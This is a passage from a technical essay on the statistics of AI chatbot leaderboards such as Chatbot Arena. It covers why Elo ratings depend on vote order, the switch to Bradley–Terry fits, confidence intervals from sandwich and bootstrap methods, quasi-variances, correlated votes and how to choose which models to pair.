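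Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, explain the problem in terms of optimization. One way to find the maximum-likelihood scores is to move them repeatedly in the direction that makes the votes more probable. Elo's rule takes one such step after each vote, using only that vote, so each step pulls the ratings towards a slightly different place. The ratings could settle if the steps shrank as votes accumulated, but Elo's step size, K, is fixed.

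### The same votes in another order

Recent votes count for more than old ones, so the order of the votes affects the ratings. Suppose A and B both start at 1,000 points with K = 32, and each wins once. If A wins first, it rises to 1,016 and B falls to 984. A is now the favourite, with an expected result of 0.546, so it loses 17.5 points when B wins the second battle. A ends at 998.5 and B at 1,001.5. If B wins first, the final ratings are reversed.

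With ten votes the difference is much larger. If A wins the first five votes and B the last five, A finishes at 975 and B at 1,025. Reversing the order puts A 50 points ahead. A Bradley–Terry fit gives them equal scores in both cases, since each won five.

In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) used simulations to measure how the order of battles affects ratings. They generated 1,000 battles between two models with a known win probability, shuffled the results into up to 10,000 orders, and recalculated the ratings for each order, starting both models at 1,400 points. They also varied K from 1 to 64. The ratings were stable when the better model won at least 60% of the time. When win probabilities were near 50%, ratings from a single order often put the wrong model ahead, especially when K was high. Averaging over 100 orders made the ratings much more stable.

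The variance formula predicts this pattern. When two models play only each other, each vote changes the gap between them by twice as much as it changes either rating, so the variance of the gap is about 87 × 2K. At K = 16, the standard deviation is about 53 points. A model that wins 51% of the time should lead by only 7 points, so a single run would leave it behind about 45% of the time. This falls to about 25% at a win probability of 55%, and to 9% at 60%.

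A very small K caused a different error. In one simulation A beat B 51% of the time and B beat C 75% of the time, while A and C never met. At K = 1, even the average over 100 orderings put B on 1,454 points and A on 1,434. B was still gaining points from C, and A could catch up only by winning points from B, which takes many battles when each one changes the ratings so little. At K = 16 the average had the right order, with A on 1,460 and B on 1,453. The simulated preferences were consistent with the order A, B, C, so the wrong orders came from the rating calculation, although Boubdir and colleagues present them as failures of transitivity.

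For the 2024 version of *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir and colleagues repeated the test on Arena votes, leaving out ties and using pairs of models with at least 300 remaining votes. Claude 1 beat Claude 2.1 in 59% of battles, and it stayed ahead whatever the order of the votes or the value of K. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 beat the June version in only 51%, and their ratings were volatile until the researchers averaged them over many orders.

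That 51% is also relevant to the question LMSYS left open about the two versions of GPT-4. It corresponds to a 7-point lead, while the March version led by 49 points in LMSYS's December ranking. The standard error of the direct comparison is at most 20 points, so the difference is modest evidence that the lead in the ranking was too large.

### What shuffling can and cannot fix

Boubdir and colleagues recommended averaging over at least 100 orderings, but Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Ranking Unraveled* that even this was not enough. They took 2,858 battles among 11 models from a tightly controlled comparison called SLAM, set K to 25 and averaged over 10,000 orderings. When they repeated the procedure, two models swapped places.

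At K = 25, the score from a single ordering of the votes has a standard deviation of about 47 points, so an average over 10,000 orderings has an error of roughly half a point. Two models that swap places must therefore have almost identical averages. Each SLAM model had only 501 to 529 battles, which leaves a standard error of about 15 points in its score under any method, so no method could reliably rank those two.

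Boubdir and colleagues printed margins of about 3 points beside their averages at K = 16. These margins measure how much the average would change with another set of shuffles, which is easily mistaken for how much it would change with another group of voters. Enough shuffling would make the margins tiny without adding any votes, and a new group of voters could still give a very different result.

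Daynauth and colleagues also compared four ranking methods on SLAM and on 244,978 Arena battles among 57 models, where some models had 954 battles and others more than 30,000. The methods were Elo, Bradley–Terry, Glicko (a chess rating system described below) and a Markov chain. The Markov chain method ranks models by how much time a random walk among them spends at each one. Each step of the walk usually goes to the winner of a randomly chosen battle.

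The first test took sets of three models in which most voters preferred the first to the second and the second to the third, and checked whether the final ranking kept that order. The second test fitted each method to three quarters of the battles and used it to predict the rest. It graded the predictions with an F1 score, which here compares the predicted number of wins with the actual number and equals 1 for a perfect match.

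| Method | Order kept, Arena | Order kept, SLAM | F1, Arena | F1, SLAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley–Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Bradley–Terry kept the voters' order most often on both datasets, but Elo predicted the Arena results best. Daynauth and colleagues attributed Bradley–Terry's weaker predictions to models with lopsided records, such as GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. They advised against Elo because it was unstable, and recommended Glicko for large, uneven datasets and Bradley–Terry for all others.

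The prediction result is puzzling because a maximum-likelihood fit reproduces each model's total wins in the votes it uses, and the remaining quarter of the votes should be similar unless it came from a different period. Liu and colleagues found almost no difference on a smaller set of Arena votes, where the mean squared prediction error was 0.1238 for Elo ratings averaged over 1,000 shuffles and 0.1234 for maximum-likelihood scores. It is therefore doubtful that Elo has a real advantage in prediction.

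### Ratings that carry their own uncertainty

An Elo rating of 1,200 looks the same after five battles as after five thousand. In 1995 the statistician Mark Glickman introduced Glicko, which gives each player a second number, the rating deviation $\sigma$. It works like a standard error, and the system uses it to decide how far to move the rating:

$$R_i'=R_i+\frac{q}{1/\sigma_i^2+1/d^2}\sum_j g(\sigma_j)(S_{ij}-E_{ij}),\qquad \sigma_i'=\sqrt{\frac{1}{1/\sigma_i^2+1/d^2}}.$$

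Here $q=\ln 10/400$, and the sum runs over the battles since the last update. The quantity $1/\sigma_i^2$ measures how much the system already knows about the player, and $1/d^2$ measures how much the new battles add:

$$\frac{1}{d^2}=q^2\sum_j g(\sigma_j)^2E_{ij}(1-E_{ij}),\qquad g(\sigma)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+3q^2\sigma^2/\pi^2}}.$$

The factor $g$ reduces the weight of battles against opponents whose ratings are uncertain. It also multiplies the rating difference in the formula for $E_{ij}$, which brings the prediction closer to 1/2.

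A newcomer to Glicko starts with a deviation of 350. If it beats an opponent with the same rating and a deviation of 30, it gains 175 points and its deviation falls to 247. An established player with a deviation of 30 would gain only 2.6 points from the same win. Glicko thus acts like Elo with a K that starts large and shrinks as evidence accumulates. If skill never changed, the deviation after $n$ even battles against well-known opponents would approach $347/\sqrt n$ points, the same as the coin formula.

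Glickman assumed that skill changes over time. His system adds a fixed amount to the variance $\sigma^2$ of a player's rating for every rating period, up to a limit. The rating of a player who returns after a long break is therefore less certain and changes more with each game. For a language model that never changes, the added variance should be zero.

Ralf Herbrich, Tom Minka and Thore Graepel of Microsoft Research designed TrueSkill for online games, including team games, and published it in 2006. It represents each player's skill as a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. As in Thurstone's model, a player's performance is normally distributed around their skill, and the better performance wins.

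New players start with $\mu=25$ and $\sigma=8.33$. After one game between two newcomers, if draws are impossible, the winner's $\mu$ rises to 29.2, the loser's falls to 20.8, and $\sigma$ falls to 7.2 for both. Leaderboards based on TrueSkill can rank players by a cautious score of $\mu-3\sigma$, which is 0 for a newcomer, 7.6 for this winner and −0.8 for the loser. If the normal distribution is right, there is a 99.9% probability that a player's true skill exceeds this score.

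TrueSkill also assumes that skill drifts, so it adds a little variance before each game, whereas Glicko adds it as time passes. The cautious score would keep a new language model from topping a leaderboard after a few lucky votes. But it would also place a new model below an equally good older one until the new model had as many votes, which would favour developers who can get more battles for their models.

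### Arena's change of method

LMSYS noticed soon after the launch that its ratings varied considerably. It looked for a K small enough to keep the ratings stable but large enough for new models to climb quickly. It eventually averaged the ratings over 1,000 shuffles of the votes, which stabilized the scores but not the confidence intervals.

LMSYS had calculated the intervals from the spread of the 1,000 results. That spread reflects the error of a single run of Elo updates, which barely depends on the number of votes. By December, for example, the June version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had 15,974 votes. The coin formula gives a standard error of about 3 points for that many votes, but a single run at K = 4 would still fluctuate by about 19 points. LMSYS acknowledged that its intervals had been too wide.

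In December 2023, LMSYS switched to a Bradley–Terry fit because Arena, unlike a chess federation, has a central record of every battle, and because most language models do not change after release. The average scores and the order of the models barely changed, but the new intervals were, correctly, wider for models with few votes and narrower for those with many.

The fit assumes that each name on the leaderboard refers to one unchanging model. LMSYS had combined the votes for the March and June versions of GPT-4 but now separated them. It warned that companies can still change the models behind their online services without telling anyone.

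### Adding the voters to the fit

The *am-ELO* paper proposed the same switch from updates to maximum likelihood, then went a step further. An ordinary fit treats all voters as equally good judges. Liu and colleagues gave each voter $k$ a reliability $\theta_k$, which multiplies the difference in scores:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta_k(R_i-R_j)}}.$$

A voter with a high $\theta_k$ nearly always picks the higher-scoring model, one with $\theta_k=0$ chooses at random, and one with a negative $\theta_k$ tends to pick the lower-scoring model. The fit estimates the scores and reliabilities together. Reversing the sign of every score and reliability turns the ranking upside down but leaves all the predictions unchanged. Liu and colleagues therefore required the reliabilities to add up to 1, assuming that most people vote sensibly. Without this constraint, five fits from random starting points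 produced two rankings in one direction and three in the other.

On votes from April to June 2023, am-ELO reduced the mean squared prediction error from 0.1234 to 0.1208, a small gain given the reported spread of about 0.003 in each figure. The benefit was clearer when some voters' choices were deliberately altered, for example by reversing them. In these tests, am-ELO reduced the inconsistency in the ranking to 30% of what the other two methods gave, except when the altered votes were all ties, which hardly affect the order. It also identified the voters whose choices had been altered with an F1 score of about 0.9.

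The test used only voters who had cast at least 50 votes, because reliability is hard to estimate from fewer. The full dataset came from 13,000 internet addresses, but only 42 voters met this requirement. The method is therefore of little use for the many visitors who vote only a few times. It also can't distinguish a careless voter from a careful one with unusual taste, since both disagree with the majority.

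### Competitors that change

An order-dependent rating is still useful when skill really changes. Suppose a player's true rating drifts at random, with a typical change of $c$ points between games. The rating then lags behind, and the formula for its variance gains a term:

$$V\approx\frac{K^2/4+c^2}{2Kb}.$$

A large K adds noise, and a small K makes the lag worse. The variance is smallest at $K=2c$, where $c$ is the typical shift in a player's skill per game, so K = 32 is best for a shift of about 16 points and K = 4 for a shift of 2 points. If a language model's true rating drifted by 2 points per battle, it would typically move 200 points over 10,000 battles. An unchanged model has no such drift, so a fixed K only adds noise to its rating.

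Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, call the failure to converge both the benefit and the drawback of online scores. They kept an online version for RedTeam Arena, a game in which people try to make models produce forbidden phrases. It rates the players, models and phrases together. Players can improve with practice, so their recent results are a better guide to their current skill than their first attempts.

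The same property could help detect an unannounced change in a commercial model. If a model suddenly became 50 points worse, an Elo rating with K = 4 would fall by about 25 points in about 120 battles, while a fit to thousands of older votes would hardly move. But chance alone moves that Elo rating by about 19 points, so a single 25-point drop would not be strong evidence of a change.

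## 2024: Bradley–Terry scores with confidence intervals

The coin formula gives the error in the gap between two models that play only each other. On a leaderboard, the gap also depends on how both models did against other models. When LMSYS replaced Elo updates with a Bradley–Terry fit in December 2023, it therefore needed confidence intervals that accounted for results across all the models.

### The information in one vote

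Let $d=\xi_A-\xi_B$ be the gap between two scores and $p$ the win probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives for that gap. A vote $y$ is 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins. Its log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of that result, has a simple slope and curvature:

$$\ell=y\ln p+(1-y)\ln(1-p),\qquad \frac{d\ell}{dd}=y-p,\qquad -\frac{d^2\ell}{dd^2}=p(1-p).$$

The slope is the surprise in the vote, and it moves the fitted gap up or down. The curvature, called the Fisher information, measures how sharply the vote distinguishes one gap from a slightly different one. The information from independent votes adds up, and with many votes the variance of the fitted gap is 1 divided by the total information.

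A vote between two evenly matched models gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 units of information. One hundred such votes give 25 units, so the estimated score difference has a variance of 1/25 = 0.04 and a standard error of 0.2 in log-odds, or about 35 Elo points. Votes between unevenly matched models give less information. If model A wins 90% of the time, each vote gives 0.09 units, and it takes 278 votes to reach 25 units. If A wins 99% of the time, it takes about 2,500.

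### Votes as an electrical network

If a third model, C, has 100 evenly split votes against A and 100 against B, the estimated A–C and C–B gaps each have a variance of 0.04. Adding them gives an indirect estimate of the gap between A and B, with a variance of 0.08.

The direct estimate carries 25 units of information and the indirect one 12.5. The best combination carries 37.5, so the variance falls to 0.0267 and the standard error to 28 points. The 200 votes involving C reduce the variance as much as 50 more direct votes on A–B would.

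The variance of the estimated score gap between any two models equals the electrical resistance between them in a network where a wire joins each pair of models. The wire between models $i$ and $j$ has conductance $c_{ij}=n_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$, where $n_{ij}$ is the number of votes on the pair and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that $i$ beats $j$. A wire's resistance is 1 over its conductance. Resistances add along a chain, and conductances add for parallel routes.

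For larger networks a matrix does the bookkeeping. Fang and colleagues note that the Fisher information of such a fit is a weighted graph Laplacian, $L$. Its diagonal entry for each model is the sum of that model's conductances, and its entry for each pair is $-c_{ij}$. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\xi_i-\hat\xi_j)=(e_i-e_j)^{\top}L^{+}(e_i-e_j),$$

where $e_i$ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position $i$, and $L^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse, which stands in for the ordinary inverse because $L$ does not have one.

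As long as the Bradley–Terry model holds, extra votes on any pair never make another gap less certain, just as an extra wire never raises the resistance between two points. But if a newcomer D has only played C, votes on their battles add nothing to the comparison of A with B. Retired models can still be useful links between listed models. In August 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* explained that battles against retired models reduce the variance of the listed models' scores.

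If $N$ votes are spread evenly over all pairs of $M$ equally good models, the estimated score gap between any two models has variance $4(M-1)/N$. With Arena's 427 models and 9.24 million votes, the standard error would be 2.4 points, compared with about 34 using only direct votes between the two models. Those direct votes would supply only about 0.5% (2/427) of the information about the gap. The rest would come from votes involving other models, and its accuracy depends on the assumption that score differences add up.

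Real votes are spread much less evenly. Models are added and removed over time, so a model from 2023 may share few opponents with one from 2026. If the only link between an old group and a new group were 400 equally split votes on one pair, every gap between the groups would have a standard error of at least 17 points, even after millions of further votes within each group.

### The sandwich variance

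These formulas assume that the fitted win probabilities are right. In the 1960s Peter Huber, and later Halbert White, worked out the variance of a maximum-likelihood estimate when the model is wrong. For each vote, let $x$ be a list with 1 for the first model, −1 for the second and 0 for all others. The sandwich variance is

$$\hat V=H^{-1}GH^{-1},\qquad H=\sum \hat p(1-\hat p)\,xx^{\top},\qquad G=\sum (y-\hat p)^2\,xx^{\top},$$

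with one score held fixed so that $H$ has an inverse. $H$ is the information that the fitted model predicts. $G$ uses the squared surprises in the actual votes, and it sits between two copies of $H^{-1}$, hence the name. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the average squared surprise is $p(1-p)$, so $G$ and $H$ agree and the sandwich reduces to the ordinary variance.

The ordinary variance formula for Bradley–Terry scores understates the noise from a pair of models when the favourite wins less often than the fit predicts. If the fit gives the favourite a 90% chance of winning but it wins 80% of the time, the average squared difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the prediction is 0.17 rather than 0.09, so the formula understates the noise from that pair by almost half.

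Ties between evenly matched models, by contrast, make the sandwich standard error smaller than the ordinary one. A tie counts as $y=\tfrac12$, which is exactly the expected score for such a pair. If 25 of 100 votes are ties, the sandwich standard error is 30 points, while the ordinary formula still gives 35.

The sandwich can fail to detect a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 60% of the time, and the pairs meet equally often, the fit predicts 50% for every pair. Every squared surprise is then 0.25, whoever wins, so $G$ equals $H$ and the intervals look normal. The sandwich gives the right error for the fitted scores, but it does not test whether those scores describe the votes well.

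### What the "true score" means

A confidence interval needs something to cover, and when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong there are no real Bradley–Terry scores. Chiang and colleagues defined the true scores as the ones that a fit would reach with unlimited votes from a stated population:

$$s=\arg\min_{\xi}\ \mathbb E\left[-y\ln p-(1-y)\ln(1-p)\right].$$

The average covers pairs as well as votes, so the true scores depend on how often each pair meets. In the 60% cycle, the three models tie only if all pairs meet equally often. If A and B meet twice as often as each of the other pairs, A's true score is 28 points above B's, with C halfway between, even though voters' preferences are the same. Chiang and colleagues chose a population in which every pair is equally common, and weighted the votes to match it.

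In an appendix, they also proposed a score that does not use the Bradley–Terry formula. It adds up the log-odds along each chain of pairs that leads from a reference model to the model being scored, then averages over the chains. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, every chain gives the same total and the method returns the usual scores. If Bradley–Terry does not hold, the average is still defined and does not depend on how often each pair met. However, the method needs a usable win rate for every pair, and a pair in which one model won every vote has infinite log-odds.

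### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates the chance error in a model's score by repeated refitting instead of algebra. From a file of $N$ votes, the computer draws $N$ votes at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. It fits the scores to this new file and repeats the process many times. The estimate is the spread of the model's scores across the refits.

The bootstrap refits the model to resamples of the actual votes, including ties and upsets, so it allows for misspecification in much the same way as the sandwich estimator. Its intervals can be lopsided, unlike those calculated as plus or minus two standard errors. It also gives the uncertainty of anything calculated from the scores, including differences between models.

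The bootstrap works poorly when a model has very few votes. Any given vote is missing from about 37% of the resampled datasets. If a new model has won only one of its ten battles, with no ties, more than a third of the refits will contain no win for it, and its score in those refits will have no finite value.

Clayton's *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations* describes the leaderboard code at a time when it handled 138 models and about 1.7 million votes. The code refitted the scores 100 times, published the median as each model's score and used quantiles of the refitted scores as error bars. With only 100 refits, each end of a 95% interval moves by about a quarter of a standard error from one run to the next, or around one Elo point for a well-tested model.

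Clayton cut the calculation from over 19 minutes to 8 seconds. Most of the 1.7 million rows were repeats of about 22,000 combinations of two models and a result, so he drew random counts for these combinations instead of drawing votes one at a time. He had first tried resampling the 22,000 combinations themselves, but that gave very different results because it kept or dropped all the votes for a combination together.

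### Testing the two kinds of interval

Chiang and colleagues computed bootstrap and sandwich intervals on a replay of 213,576 real votes. The two often looked identical, and both covered the "truth" every time. The sandwich intervals were wider than the bootstrap ones when there were few votes, narrower when there were many, and more stable throughout.

That perfect coverage is weak evidence, as the paper acknowledges. The "true" scores came from fitting the full set of votes, so the estimates were bound to approach them as the replay used more of those votes. The test also used intervals widened to account for looking at all the models at once.

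The true scores behind real votes are unknown, so a proper test of coverage needs a simulation. Chiang and colleagues drew each model's score at random from a beta distribution with most of its weight near 0 and 1. They generated votes from the Bradley–Terry formula, computed 95% intervals and counted how many contained the true scores. Over 20 trials, coverage centred on 95% regardless of the number of models, and the two methods' intervals were almost equally wide. The intervals grew wider as more models shared the same number of votes, as the network formula predicts.

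For any one model, 20 trials are too few to distinguish 95% coverage from 90%, since the expected number of misses is one at 95% and two at 90%. Averaging over many models helps. The scores in the main simulation also lay within one unit of log-odds, or 174 Elo points, a narrower range than on the real leaderboard, though the paper reports similar results for other settings.

A more important limitation is that the simulated votes were independent and followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the ordinary variance would have passed this test too. The simulation shows that the code works and that the large-sample formulas are accurate enough at this scale, but it does not test the case the sandwich variance was designed for, in which the votes do not follow the model.

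Theory supports the large-sample formulas, but it took time to develop. Classical results assume a fixed number of parameters, while a leaderboard gains one with every new model. Fang and colleagues trace the proofs that fitted scores still follow a normal distribution as the number of models grows. These proofs first covered the case where every pair has met (1999), then random networks where few pairs have met (2023), and then more general networks. The results for general networks require that no model be too much better connected than the rest.

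Arena's network of comparisons was dense in Clayton's data. Each pair of models can account for at most six of his 22,000 combinations (three results, with either model shown first), so at least 39% of all pairs had been compared.

### Which method ran when

The early-2024 paper on Chatbot Arena gives "smaller size in large samples" as the reason for choosing to deploy the sandwich intervals, but the leaderboard's own records suggest a different history.

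LMSYS introduced bootstrap intervals for the Bradley–Terry fit on 7 December 2023. In August 2024, *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* still explained how to compute a bootstrap. Clayton found a bootstrap in the code when the site had seven times as many votes as the paper. On 23 July 2025, LMArena wrote that it had computed its intervals by bootstrapping "up until now" and had recently moved to a closed-form equation.

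The public leaderboard therefore used the bootstrap from December 2023 until about July 2025. The paper's sentence probably describes its own analysis, or a plan that the leaderboard code did not yet follow. The July 2025 equation comes from the central limit theorem for M-estimators (estimates that minimize a sum of losses), which gives the sandwich variance. LMArena found the new intervals very close to bootstrap ones.

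The published intervals widened at the same time for another reason. LMArena had begun giving more weight to battles between rarely seen models, which makes the scores fairer to those models but noisier.

### The Arena-Rank example

LMArena later released the new code as a package called Arena-Rank. It runs more than 30 times as fast as the old version, partly because it no longer refits the scores. The announcement includes a short example that fits a plain Bradley–Terry model to about 140,000 votes. The table shows five of the top ten models from that example, with the standard errors added.

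| Model | Score | Variance | Standard error | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,124.07 | 10.85 | 3.29 | 1,117.61 to 1,130.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview | 1,097.88 | 65.67 | 8.10 | 1,082.00 to 1,113.77 |
| Grok 4 | 1,093.34 | 57.84 | 7.61 | 1,078.44 to 1,108.25 |
| DeepSeek R1, May version | 1,074.48 | 13.84 | 3.72 | 1,067.19 to 1,081.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,061.26 | 9.22 | 3.04 | 1,055.31 to 1,067.22 |

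Each interval extends 1.96 standard errors above and below the score, which for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.96 × 3.29 = 6.46 points. Grok 4 had joined the leaderboard only that month. Its variance is about five times as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, which suggests that it had roughly a fifth as many votes.

Readers often compare two models by checking whether their intervals overlap. The intervals of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash do, by 0.03 points, so this check finds no clear difference. But the gap between them is 13.2 points. If the errors in the two scores are independent, their variances add, and the standard error of the gap is

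$$\sqrt{13.84+9.22}=4.80.$$

The gap is 2.75 standard errors, which would happen by chance only about 6 times in 1,000 if the models were equally good.

The overlap check is too strict because it adds the two standard errors (3.72 + 3.04 = 6.76) instead of taking the square root of the sum of their squares. It allows for large errors in opposite directions in both scores, which rarely happens. For two models with the same standard error $s$, the intervals separate only when the gap exceeds $3.92s$, while $2.77s$ is enough for a 95% test. Two intervals that don't overlap still indicate a difference, because the standard error of a gap is never larger than the sum of the two standard errors.

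The ten models in LMArena's example form 45 pairs. In 17 of them the intervals don't overlap. In another 11 they overlap, but the gap between the scores exceeds 1.96 standard errors, calculated as above, so the overlap check misses 11 of the 28 pairs that a direct test would separate. Someone who tests all 45 pairs should expect a few false alarms, and statisticians have ways to correct for that.

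### The pinned model

The calculation for DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash treated their errors as independent. Whether that is reasonable depends on the zero of the scale. In the three-model example, with 100 even votes on each pair, the standard error of the gap between A and B is 28 points under every convention, because votes determine gaps. The standard errors of the single scores change completely:

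| Fixed at zero | Standard error of A | Of B | Of C | A–B gap, if the errors were independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C's score | 28 | 28 | 0 | 40 |
| A's score | 0 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| The average score | 16 | 16 | 16 | 23 |

A pinned model's score is set by convention, so it has no uncertainty. The error in the votes that link it to the other models shows up in their scores instead. With C pinned, if C loses more votes than expected by chance, the scores of A and B both rise. Their errors therefore have a positive covariance, and the calculation that treats them as independent gives 40 points instead of 28. With the average pinned, one score can rise only if others fall, so the covariance is negative and the same calculation gives 23.

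The correct formula includes the covariance:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\xi_A-\hat\xi_B)=\operatorname{Var}(\hat\xi_A)+\operatorname{Var}(\hat\xi_B)-2\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\xi_A,\hat\xi_B).$$

With C pinned, the variances are 0.0267 each and the covariance is 0.0133, which gives 0.0267, the same as the network calculation. (This covariance concerns errors in the fitted scores. The covariances that Ameli and colleagues fitted to Arena votes describe something else, namely Thurstone's correlation between voters' reactions to two models.)

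Fang and colleagues cite a recommendation to pin the average score, because this minimizes the variance of the scores. Pinning the average makes the covariances between scores negative, but with hundreds of well-connected models they are tiny, so treating the errors as independent introduces little error. If LMArena's example instead pins one model outside its top ten, the covariances are positive and the gaps between scores are even clearer than calculated above.

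### Quasi-variances

A leaderboard could publish all the covariances, but for 427 models that means 91,378 numbers. Firth (1998), in *QV Calculator*, offered a more compact solution for statistical tables of any kind. He gave each item a single number $t_i$, its quasi-variance, chosen so that the variance of every difference is as close as possible to a simple sum:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\xi_i-\hat\xi_j)\approx t_i+t_j.$$

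Readers can then treat the errors as independent and get nearly the right answer for any pair. In the three-model example, each quasi-variance is 0.0133, which corresponds to a quasi standard error of 20 points. Multiplying by √2 gives the correct standard error of 28 points for the difference between two models. Quasi-variances don't depend on which model is pinned. Ridout proposed the idea in 1989, and Easton, Peto and Babiker proposed it independently in 1991. Firth's program minimizes the squared errors in the logarithm of the variances, so that small variances are as accurate in percentage terms as large ones.

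Firth illustrated the method with the damage rates of five types of ship. The first type was the reference, so its value was set to zero. Types 2 and 5 had estimates of −0.54 and 0.33, with standard errors of 0.23 and 0.31, and their 95% intervals overlap. Both estimates share the error in the reference type, so treating their errors as independent understates the gap, at 2.3 standard errors. The quasi-variances, 0.0127 and 0.0539, add up to 0.0666, which matches the variance of the difference from the full calculation to four decimal places and gives a gap of 3.4 standard errors.

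Gayle and Lambert (2006) presented the later work of Firth and de Menezes to sociologists as a solution to the "reference category problem". *Quasi Variances for Estimated Abilities* (2025) documents a function that applies this method to Bradley–Terry scores in the statistical language R.

In electrical terms, quasi-variances replace the network with a star, in which one resistor joins each model to a common hub. A suitable star always exists for three models. For larger fields it is an approximation, and Firth reported errors below 1% in the ship example. The approximation would work less well for a leaderboard with a bottleneck, such as one with two old models and two new ones where the variance of a gap is five times as large between the groups as within them. No star can reproduce both variances, and Firth's method would give standard errors 71% too large within the groups and 24% too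 small between them. Such a board would need the covariances, or a standard error for each gap that readers look up.

### Votes that are not independent

Every method so far adds up information as if each vote came from a different person with an unrelated prompt. Suppose that 100 even votes on a pair come from ten people who vote ten times each, and that each person always favours the same model. There are really only ten opinions, and the standard error of the gap is 110 points instead of 35. For $m$ votes per person with a correlation of $\rho$ between any two of them, the variance grows by a factor of

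$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With ten votes each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9 and the standard error is 48 points.

Chiang and colleagues counted 243,329 votes from 90,051 users, an average of 2.7 each. If votes from the same user had a correlation of 0.1 and everyone voted equally often, standard errors would be only 8% higher than if all votes were independent. Heavy users would raise them further. For example, if nine people voted once and a tenth voted 18 times, the average would still be 2.7 votes per person, but the average vote would come from someone who cast about 12, and standard errors would be 46% higher. The paper does not estimate the correlation, so these percentages are only illustrations.

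Arena pairs models at random, so a voter's personal liking for one model is rarely counted twice. With 50 models in rotation, someone who votes 18 times will see any particular model less than once on average. But a taste for something that many models share, such as long answers, affects all 18 votes.

Chiang and colleagues, using another version of GPT-4 as the judge, found that GPT-4 beat Llama 2 70B on 97% of sampled prompts about programming games in Python but on only 53% of those about films. If each voter's prompt is chosen independently from the whole population, the chance of a win or a loss already includes this variation between topics, so it does not make the standard errors wrong. They can be wrong, however, when similar prompts arrive in batches, for instance when a class of students submits the same exercise.

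Arena's topics looked diverse in 2024, when the paper's analysis found 600 clusters of prompts, the largest with about 1% of the total. Exact repeats of prompts were a bigger problem. In July 2025, LMArena began to limit the number of votes it kept for each of the most frequent prompts, which removed about 10% of all votes. In September it added a filter for users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. Both steps reduce the most extreme clustering, but the data still include ordinary people who vote many times.

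Votes on the video leaderboards could depend on each other more directly. When LMArena opened these leaderboards on Discord in August 2025, several people could vote on the same pair of videos, and the models' names appeared after two votes, so up to two anonymous votes could concern the same pair. How alike such votes are will vary, but the 2024 paper gives a rough idea for text. Two graduate students who judged the same battles agreed on 90% of them for one pair of models and 79% for another. In both pairs, one model won most of the battles, so chance agreement would have been about 79% and 76%, which implies correlations of about 0.5 and 0.2. With two votes per battle, these correlations would widen the standard errors by 10 to 23%. Since the video arena moved to the main website, only the person who wrote the prompt can vote, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

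Both kinds of interval can allow for clusters if the data show who cast each vote. With the sandwich, the analyst squares each person's total surprise instead of the surprise from each vote. In the example of ten stubborn voters, each person's total is 5 or −5, so $G$ is 10 × 25 = 250 instead of 100 × 0.25 = 25. The variance is ten times as large, which gives the correct 110 points. With the bootstrap, the analyst draws people, along with all their votes, instead of single votes. The leaderboard code that Clayton described drew single votes.

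The question became more relevant in May 2026, when Arena began counting battles that interrupt an ordinary chat with one model. Arena reported that the extra votes tighten the confidence intervals. These battles carry over the earlier conversation, so any votes from the same conversation share a voter and a subject, and contain less information than the same number of votes from different people.

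## 2024: choosing which models to pair

A leaderboard can learn more from a limited number of votes by choosing which two models to show each visitor. A battle between closely matched models gives more information about the gap between them than one with an obvious winner, and later votes on a pair add less than early ones. In 2024, Chatbot Arena's researchers published a rule for adaptive sampling, which means choosing the next pair based on the votes already cast. Earlier research on the same problem had reached several different answers, mostly because the researchers had different goals.

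### What the votes are for

Suppose A and B are almost level, and C and D are almost level with each other but 200 Elo points lower. A site that only needs to find the best model can soon drop C and D and pair only A with B. To put all four in order, it must also separate C from D. To estimate the scores, it also needs battles between the two groups to measure the 200-point gap. To estimate every win probability without relying on the Bradley–Terry formula, it has to test all six pairs, because without the formula, votes on one pair give no information about another.

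The table shows how the votes should be divided in the long run. The row for scores uses the D-optimality criterion explained below, and the row for win probabilities minimizes the average standard error.

| Goal | A–B | C–D | Each of the four other pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find the best model | nearly all | almost none | almost none |
| Order all four models | nearly half | nearly half | almost none |
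| Estimate the scores | 24% | 24% | 13% |
| Estimate every win probability | 18% | 18% | 16% |

Drawing pairs at random gives each of the six pairs about 17% of the votes. This split is close to ideal for estimating win probabilities, and for estimating scores it needs only about 2% more votes than the best split. But if the only goal is to learn whether A or B is better, random drawing wastes about five votes in six.

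### Optimal design

Optimal design is the branch of statistics that studies how best to divide a fixed number of measurements. For paired comparisons, a design gives each pair a share of the votes. The usual criterion is the determinant of the information matrix, with one score held fixed. A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible values for all the scores together. A design that maximizes the determinant is called D-optimal.

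Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe (2019), in *The Semi-Algebraic Geometry of Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Model*, apply a standard test for D-optimality. With $M$ models and $N$ votes, every pair must satisfy

$$p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})\,\operatorname{Var}(\hat\xi_i-\hat\xi_j)\le\frac{M-1}{N}.$$

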